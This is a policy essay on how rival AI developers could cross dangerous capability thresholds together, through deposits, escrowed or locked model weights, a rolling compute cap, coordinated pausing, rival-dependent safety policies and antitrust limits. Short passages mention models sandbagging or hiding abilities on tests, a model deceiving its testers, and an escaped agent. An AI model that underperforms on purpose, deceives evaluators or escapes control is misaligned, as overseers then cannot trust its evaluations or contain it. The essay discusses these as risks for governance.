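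In their model, an aggressive state refrains from using its advantage only if its deposit is at least as large as what it would gain. This is the deposit formula when detection is certain and there are no false accusations. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack, so it would spend the money too. A large enough deposit restrains both kinds of state. With such deposits, neither of two rival developers would have to work out whether the other secretly wanted to jump ahead.

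The right size for a deposit is hard to set. A deposit that is very large today might become trivial to a country once powerful AI has transformed its economy, but one large enough to matter then may be politically impossible now. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Leaders may also change, or become more aggressive as their power grows, so a deposit that would restrain a government today might not restrain it later.

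Deciding when to return the deposit is another problem. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a named threshold, the state could wait until it gets its assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest holding the deposit for a substantial period after the threshold, to give other countries time to negotiate or catch up. The timing would be easier to set for developers crossing together, because the holder could return their deposits once everyone had crossed and a head start was no longer worth much.

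Alternatively, the state could make a deposit that it never gets back but can still use. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips are probably a better deposit than money, because a country with powerful AI would still need computing power, and losing some would slow it down. But chips go out of date within a few years, so the owner would have to keep sending new ones. The host might also use its physical access to spy on the models. And the threat of losing the chips would be weak if the owner kept most of its chips at home.

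A state with powerful AI might simply take its deposit back by force. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach, so the state would have to attack its adversary and the holder at the same time. A developer has no army, but it might be able to sabotage the escrow if its model could break into well-defended computer systems.

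Patell and Guest also describe a punishment that needs no outside holder. A system that detected a first strike would automatically lock or damage the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. They compare this to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Automatic penalties make it harder to delay punishment by arguing, as Russia and the United States did over the 9M729 missile. But forged evidence or a faulty sensor could trigger a disaster, and a manual override would give the guilty state a way to escape.

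Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today, and far from obvious that it should.

### What developers could deposit, and with whom

Developers could already deposit money with a bank or escrow agent under an ordinary contract, or put digital coins in a smart contract that pays them out when it receives an inspector's signed report. The smart contract can't favour one side, but it also can't correct a mistaken report. A bank or escrow agent can use judgement, but it has to keep the money safe, and Han, Lin and Yu note that thefts were common at centralised cryptocurrency exchanges. The greater difficulty is the size of the deposit, since a developer might be unable to raise $200 billion, or might willingly forfeit it for a decisive lead.

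Placing chips abroad is only a proposal, but it might suit companies better than it suits states. A developer could put part of its computing capacity in a country that none of the parties controls and continue to train models there. The host should not gain from a breach, or it would have a reason to declare one. The agreement could require the host to destroy forfeited chips instead of keeping them, and to act only on a finding signed by inspectors from several countries.

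Developers could also deposit model weights. Each would give a third party an encrypted copy of its best model, and the third party would release it to the others if that developer crossed the threshold early. The penalty would grow with the advantage gained by cheating, because rivals would receive the model that had put the cheat ahead. The penalty would work even though the developer kept its own copy. But a developer planning to cheat would deposit an older model and hide the new one, so inspectors would still have to find the new model. Releasing a deposited model would also give a dangerous system to several more organisations, which might lack adequate safeguards.

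In the second, the developers couldn't use their new models until a third party released the keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a version called model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body holds the decryption key. Researchers could train and test a model on those chips but couldn't release it or move it elsewhere without permission. The oversight body could let the developers cross the threshold together by sending them all their keys on the same day. The locks would be less effective against automated AI research, because a developer could use a locked model to help design the next one if the testing rules were loose. The proposal therefore recommends combining model locking with other measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training.

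Any copy that leaves a developer's premises gives thieves another place to attack, and an escrow holding several companies' best models would be an especially attractive target. The companies have disclosed little about how they protect weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on their promises to the American government. They averaged 22.9% on the security of model weights, the lowest result for any commitment, compared with 92.2% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images. A low score could reflect secrecy as well as weak protection, and full disclosure could itself make the weights less secure, according to the study.

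The developers could reduce the risk of theft by storing the encrypted files with one organisation and splitting each key among several others in different countries. A thief would then have to steal both the files and enough parts of the keys to unlock them. The danger would return whenever the keyholders combined their parts, so they would need a secure place to do it. They would also need a rule for how many must agree to a release. If all of them had to agree, a single government could block a release by pressuring the keyholder in its own country. If three out of five were enough, no single government could do this, but three keyholders acting together could unlock the models without permission.

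## Rolling thresholds: one timetable for every developer's training

Developers could also cross together without depositing money or models, if a regulator put them all on the same calendar. The closest existing plan for a joint crossing is a forum post, *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Every developer would train under the same cap on the size of a training run. The regulator would test the new models together, let those that passed go on sale on the same day, and then raise the cap. Developers would therefore cross on a set date, and a hold would begin if no model passed.

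### One full cycle

The cap could limit the number of calculations in a training run, which developers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One cycle would run as follows:

1. Each developer registers a plan that describes how it expects its model to behave and what would make it halt the run.
2. On 1 January the regulator raises the cap, and registered runs up to the new size may begin.
3. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived at the same moment. It takes later ones in order of arrival.
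4. From July to December it tests the models, partly with secret tests. Outsiders, including rival developers, get limited access and can try to show that a model is unsafe.
5. On 31 December it approves the models that behaved as their developers predicted and showed no sign of deception or other unsafe behaviour. Developers can then sell them with few restrictions on how customers use them.
6. Safety researchers spend the next year studying the approved models and writing new tests. The cap rises again, and models two or three generations old no longer need oversight.

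The proposal sets neither the pace of the calendar nor a growth factor for the cap. One reader used a tripling every year as an example. The proposal would also delay any larger run until researchers have had time to study the previous generation. If they need the whole year, each cycle lasts two years. If the cap rises every January, they have only six months to write new tests before the next models arrive.

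The plan relies mainly on access to the American market to secure compliance. The author argues that a frontier training run costs so much that it would be foolish to train a model that couldn't be sold in the United States. Drug companies already abandon drugs that the American regulator won't approve, even if their own country's regulator would. The United States would make approval more attractive by regulating approved models very lightly, and could refuse to export advanced chips to countries that didn't comply.

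This should work on a company that makes its money by selling access to its models. It has less influence over a state project, or over a company that wants a new model mainly to help build the next one. The author assumes that China doesn't want to spend heavily to get ahead if the United States holds back. If another country did jump ahead, the author says, "you probably amend the plan".

### Three cycles for a leader and a follower

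Suppose the cap starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI, and triples every January. A run at the cap takes the leader two months and the follower four, and both add enough computing power to keep those times constant as runs get larger. Without a timetable, each starts its next run as soon as it finishes the last, so the leader's lead grows by two months with every generation.

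| Cycle | Cap (FLOP) | Leader's head start in sales, no timetable | Head start in sales, with timetable | Head start in finishing training, with timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 months | None | 2 months |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 months | None | 2 months |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 6 months | None | 2 months |

With the timetable, the leader finishes on 1 March but can't start a larger run until January, so its lead stops growing. It also has less reason to hurry, because skipping safety tests to save two weeks wouldn't let it start selling before 31 December. In the game from the first section, this lowers the payoff for rushing while the other developer keeps to the timetable, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

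But the leader can use its finished model inside the company for ten months before release, while the follower has eight. The regulator approves models for sale, and the author concedes that the plan doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. If the threshold that matters is automated research, the leader crosses it in March and the follower in May, and a two-month lead may be well worth hurrying for. A commenter on the post predicted that a developer close to a breakthrough would push ahead without planning to submit the model at all. To prevent this, the regulator would need a rule on internal use, such as the waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

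The June deadline gives any developer close to missing it a new reason to hurry. One that expects to finish in early July has a strong motive to skip whatever it can. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If the two developers' own computing power grew at that rate while the cap tripled each year, each run would take 1.2 times as long as the one before. The follower's runs would take 4 months, then 4.8, then 5.8. In the fourth year its run would take 6.9 months, so it would miss the deadline and join the queue behind everyone who had met it.

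A six-month window also favours developers with many chips. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that they can last about nine months before extending them stops being worthwhile. Developers limited to six months would need more chips at once for the same training.

The cap's growth rate matters too. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a cap that rose at the same rate would slow nobody down. If the cap only tripled each year while developers' computing power kept to the trend, by the third cycle they could train models 2.8 times larger than the rules allowed. The author wants to avoid this "compute overhang", in which unused computing power lets developers scale up a new method very suddenly, and argues that a cap that keeps rising will prevent it, but on these figures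 the cap would only slow the build-up.

### Raising the cap a little at a time

One reader of the proposal asked why the cap should jump once a year. The reader argued that a fixed interval for training and testing discourages rushing even if developers start at different times. The regulator could instead raise the cap every week or month. Raising it by about 9.6% a month would triple it in a year.

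The author replied that a smoother rise could make the tests more reliable, because each model would be only slightly larger than those testers had already studied. But developers would hurry to launch before larger models made theirs outdated, and the regulator would have to give up testing models side by side.

The first of these drawbacks depends on when the waiting period starts. A developer gains by training quickly if the regulator decides a fixed time after the model is submitted, but finishing early brings no earlier sale if the regulator decides exactly twelve months after the developer registers the run. A rival that registered a month later would release its model a month later, with 9.6% more computing power behind it. Neither developer would have much of a lead, though they wouldn't quite cross together. Smaller steps would also reduce what a developer could gain by cheating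 at any one of them, as they did in the missile example. And if a threefold jump brought a dangerous ability that nobody expected, several companies would acquire it within the same six months.

A better argument for a common date is that it lets the regulator test models side by side. If five models take the same tests and four pass, the fifth developer would struggle to argue that the standard is impossible to meet. No developer can wait to see how a rival's model fails and then train its own to avoid the same result. A developer that has fixed a fault in its own model can also tell the regulator to look for it in the others. Developers would have a commercial motive to search hard for faults in rivals' models, but also to exaggerate what they found. Because all the testing would happen at once, the author suggests that the regulator's staff alternate between writing tests and applying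 them.

### What happens when a model fails

If every model of the new size fails, the regulator postpones the next increase until one passes, so no developer falls behind a rival during the wait. If only one developer's model fails, that developer has to wait while its rivals sell theirs. With two developers, the one that passes has the market to itself. This restores the first-mover advantage but gives it to the developer whose model passed the safety tests, so both have a reason to be careful. One approval is enough for the cap to rise again, and the plan doesn't specify whether the developer that failed may train at the larger size.

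A commenter expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause as AI approached superintelligence, since any such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. The author hopes that a published schedule and a record of approvals would make this less likely. The regulator would have to decide on time and would have no power to judge a model's politics, and its staff would have to sell any relevant investments.

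As a further protection, models become exempt from oversight after two generations, so a refusal can delay a developer but not block it permanently. This concession is risky because a developer whose model failed for deceiving its testers could release it unchanged once rival models had passed in that cycle and the next two.

### More capability from the same training run

Developers can also get more out of a model after training it, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Both use more computing power at inference, when the finished model is running. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a hypothesis that computing power at inference can replace computing power in training, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, a developer could match next year's model, trained with three times the computing power, by using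 three times as much on each answer. This would be expensive in a product with millions of users, but perhaps affordable for a smaller number of copies doing AI research inside the company.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme illustration, in which a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference compute. Ansari also found that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code place no obligations on inference.

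Further gains come from post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions after pretraining has taught it to predict text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that newer post-training methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. GPT-5 probably used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

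The rolling plan lists this problem first among its weaknesses and raises the question of whether the regulator should also approve how a developer runs its model. That might close the gap, but it would give up some of the light regulation that is supposed to make approval worth having.

### Does computing power still track capability?

The plan works only if a model's size is a reasonable guide to what it can do, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on this. Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, found a 16- to 60-fold reduction each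 year in models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method.

If each year the cap triples and methods become ten times as efficient, developers' effective computing power grows 30-fold a year. To limit that growth to threefold, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 70% a year.

A cap might also slow these efficiency gains, because some of them seem to depend on scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the basis of today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But Epoch AI also points to a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

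In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training. A forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models might have used more, since Anthropic had said only "most". The models Anthropic described would still have needed at most a fifth of the first-year cap in the worked example. They also did not exceed the 10²⁶ line that *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports for California and New York law, though some may exceed the EU's line of 10²⁵. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the former White House adviser David Sacks associates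 leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP.

A cap on the size of each run also leaves most research unrestricted. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went on work such as experiments and generating training data. A leader that finished its run in March could therefore use the rest of the year for experiments that each stayed below the cap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to improve capabilities, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example.

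The rolling plan doesn't directly regulate algorithmic progress. Its author admits this, but doubts that regulators could recognise a new algorithm that needed testing. They could at least count computing power. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends compute thresholds on similar grounds, provided that officials can update them quickly and combine them with other measures. Ansari would keep compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that may be highly capable. That seems more realistic than using them as the sole limit in a joint crossing.

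### A limit on measured capability

The regulator could instead set its limit by what models can do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Pachocki's proposed "common limits" would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A developer with a better algorithm could reach such a limit sooner and with fewer chips, but would have to stop at the same capability level as everyone else. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

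A yearly calendar may be too slow for such a limit, though. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, it would have taken eleven months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68, the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. At the new rate it would take less than seven weeks, while the rolling plan sets aside six months for testing alone. OpenAI also measured its models on text from its own codebase, so a regulator couldn't score a rival in the same way unless OpenAI shared that text.

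Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called pretraining loss (another name for the same measure) an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably once fully trained.

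Tests of finished models would capture that difference, but a developer that wanted to stay below the limit would have a reason to make its models score low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers could train models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that models might also hide their abilities without being told to. Customers might discover that a model on sale could do more than its tests had shown, but they couldn't check a model that the developer kept for its own research. The regulator could limit both computing power and measured capability, and stop a run as soon as it reached either limit. A developer that cheated would then have to hide its use of chips as well as what its model could do.

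## Coordinated pausing and company policies that depend on rivals

A yearly cap on training needs a regulator to set it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how developers might stop together with or without a regulator. Under this scheme, if one company got a dangerous test result, all of them would stop related work. Companies have also written policies that depend on what their rivals do. Some favour joint restraint, while others would let every developer cross a threshold with weak safeguards.

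### From a failed test to resumed work

The 2023 scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, and publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on similar models of their own.
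4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. The developers resume work only after reaching a safety threshold.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to keep their frontier models' weights private. Alaga and Schuett suggest making it harder to end a pause than to start one, for example by requiring the model to pass tougher and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

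The coordinated pausing scheme leaves open what result counts as a failure and which models count as similar. The definition of "similar" determines who gains from a pause. Suppose developer A is two months ahead of B when A's model fails, and A pauses for three months. If B keeps training, it ends up a month ahead. If both stop at once, A keeps its two-month lead. But if B's weaker model doesn't yet count as similar, B can train for two more months before it has to stop, and the two are level when the pause ends. A narrow definition would therefore lead to a joint crossing and give B a reason to want A's model to fail.

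Alaga and Schuett see part of this danger. They warn that developers who are behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. They also warn that a developer that runs its own tests might, deliberately or not, run them in a way that keeps its models below the danger threshold. Without a rule, they expect the other developers would want to resume before the one whose model failed. A developer that honestly reported a failure could then lose its lead.

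### Four ways to run it

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who checks that developers have stopped | Who tells the other developers | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer for itself |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers | The developer whose model failed | The developers together |
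| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett regard the voluntary version of coordinated pausing as a stopgap, because money or prestige could easily outweigh public pressure. An agreement between developers would add contractual penalties, but a developer could still pay the fine and keep working. The developers could instead each join an industry body. The obvious candidate was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It could have required members to promise to pause.

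Their preferred version is the shared auditor, which they think comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what developers might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, and its access to the models would let it check, to some extent, that work had stopped. It could also end the pause for everyone on the same day, so no developer would gain by restarting first. But developers could lose billions of dollars because of the auditor's judgement, so they would have to trust it and know their main competitors had joined. Testing is also risky, because an auditor looking for a dangerous behaviour has to try to bring it about.

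A legal requirement would add investigative powers and fines. It would also bind developers that would never sign a contract, though Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that an agreement was more realistic than a law.

### What developers have taken up

Developers now routinely carry out the first step. The second has happened only in isolated cases, such as OpenAI's pause in September 2026, though that pause was prompted by an escaped agent rather than a failed evaluation. The third step exists only in part. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but that few details of how it works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a pilot exercise that year.

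None of these arrangements includes the central requirement of the 2023 scheme, that a developer stop when a rival's model fails a test. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity might well have counted as a failure. Under the scheme, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would then have had to stop work on similar models, but no contract or law required them to. Several companies did pledge in September 2026 to slow down together.

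Before Alaga and Schuett's paper, a survey they cite found that 93% of 51 experts agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The same year, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every company to pause large training runs for six months. No company paused, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes to each company's doubt that the others would follow.

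### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the earliest promises that depend on a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead quotes the promise as still in place in 2025.

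This would end a race by having the follower drop out, much as in Stafford and Trager's pact. The leader would then cross the threshold alone, with more help and less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and a company that thinks itself the most careful will rarely decide that a rival qualifies. The trigger also works badly in a close race. If three companies each have a fair chance of success within two years, each could wait for the other two to drop out.

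### Permission to relax safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause before February 2026.

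The argument for such a clause is that one company's safeguards achieve little once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a second unprotected model adds little risk if a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from the first. It is much less convincing for automated research, where each system might escape control by itself, so a reckless company would add to the risk even if a rival had already been reckless. If every such system had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 10% with one system, 19% with two and 41% with five.

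If every developer had the same clause, the most careless one would set the standard for the rest, who would have to stay above its level, but perhaps only slightly. The duty to announce the change could also prompt other companies to use the clause, since they would learn from each announcement that another developer had lowered its safeguards.

### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's original policy did not depend on rivals in this way. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In the version that replaced it on 24 February 2026, Anthropic wrote of its own recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

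An appendix to that version sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern a "highly capable" model, which at the time meant one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
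- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong's model of a race, where the leader is more cautious when its lead is bigger. A follower can therefore end Anthropic's delay by catching up. In the second, Anthropic acts like a player in an assurance game who will hold back if the others do. It demands far stronger evidence than the better-than-even odds that were enough in the two-developer example, and demands it for every competitor. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of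 providing strong evidence, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

Anthropic promises no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, or where nobody can tell whether any competitor is, although a pause would have the greatest benefits and the greatest drawbacks in that situation. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but rivals can't rely on that as they could have relied on a duty to pause.

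Many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz expressed the wider worry by asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The old pledge would have been hard to keep in a close race, and Anthropic's rivals had never promised to match it. But when a company abandons an unconditional promise before keeping it has required much sacrifice, its conditional promises also become harder to believe, and those work only if rivals believe them.

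The table compares where these clauses lead.

| Clause | When it applies | What the developer does | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stops competing and helps | The rival crosses alone |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, though not to the rival's level | Joint crossing with weak safeguards |
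| Anthropic, ahead | No competitor is close | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead has gone | Restraint by one developer, for a time |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | All competitors near the frontier have strong safeguards | Delays until it matches them | Joint restraint, then crossing with safeguards |
| Anthropic, other close races | A competitor is careless, or nobody can tell | Makes no promise to delay | Possible joint crossing without adequate safeguards |

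Better verification would move developers from the last row to the one above it. But it could also confirm a rival's lapse, which would trigger the clause in the second row. Verification alone therefore wouldn't determine whether these policies produce restraint.

### What American law lets competitors agree

Each company can adopt clauses like these by itself. A company that pauses alone does not violate section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", because the section applies only to agreements. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", without hearing the companies' reasons. As Felstead explains, these include agreements to limit output, and a promise among rivals to stop developing and releasing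 products looks very much like one.

Of the four versions of coordinated pausing, voluntary pauses carry little legal risk and a contract among developers carries the most. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they aren't antitrust experts, suggested that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead is less sure. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output, and a court might give that effect more weight than the form of the contracts. The problem would largely disappear if a statute ordered developers to stop at a given threshold, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

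Good intentions may not protect a coordinated pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be kinder to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal agency can't restrain.

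The commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed. A deposit that a developer forfeits for launching early would be strong evidence, and a court might refuse to enforce the forfeiture if it found the contract unlawful. A private agreement to cross a threshold on a common date looks especially open to legal challenge, since the faster company would be promising its competitors to keep a finished product from customers. If a regulator imposed the date, as in the rolling timetable, the developers would need no agreement with one another.

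### The argument over an exemption

Until 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had joint guidelines on when competitors may collaborate. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff backed a roughly similar bill in July, with a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. As described, the bill would not cover an agreement about the pace of AI development.

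On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI has also said it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards now, while supporting mandatory national rules.

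Altman's willingness to start without an exemption is reasonable for much safety work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Companies that compare testing methods or write a technical standard together can expect a court to weigh the benefits. They can't count on that for an agreement to hold back new models, and Altman's willingness to proceed doesn't make such an agreement lawful.

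Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

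If a court accepted that theory, policy clauses that depend on what rivals do would become riskier too. A company that publicly promises to hold back if its competitors do has made something like an offer, and a competitor that publishes a matching promise has arguably accepted it. The companies could reply that each had set its own policy in public and remained free to change it. That defence would be stronger for Anthropic's appendix, which any company could read and ignore, than for weeks of private talks about pace.

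Regulators were wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion, and objected that the regulations would shield established companies from new competitors, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Later that month another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The title of a Law360 article gives the administration's response: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

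Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, because an agreement among today's leading developers could protect their position as well as the public. Antitrust specialists mostly share it. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts from across the political spectrum by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common view was that existing law was adequate but guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan by issuing a business review letter, and the FTC can give a similar advisory opinion.

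Because a letter of that kind would have to describe the plan, developers would have to say exactly what they meant to coordinate. It would not have prevented the *Buist* case, though, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. One respondent to the Chamber's survey rejected an exemption and preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. Such regulation could also give developers a legal duty to stop, which would be their strongest defence against a claim that they had conspired. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to impose such a duty.

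## The 2026 pledges to slow down and the White House accord

No law specifies when frontier developers must stop, so they have had to rely on promises. They made several between July and November 2026, but none set a common date for crossing a threshold or included a deposit, fine or other agreed penalty.

In June, Anthropic had proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American, it pointed loosely to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles, the kind of agreement that Russia allegedly broke in secret for years. Anthropic said all the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down, but it gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

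| Date in 2026 | Event | Who took on an obligation | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees sign a statement | Nobody | Nothing; they asked the US government for help |
| 3 September | Five state legislators call for a pacing framework | Nobody | Nothing; they asked developers to negotiate one |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing | Anthropic | To give outside evaluators employee-like access, starting at once |
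| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | OpenAI | No promise to anyone else; it resumed on 1 October |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies | To set up four layers of controls and audits |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic | To wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and to delay its next training run until January |

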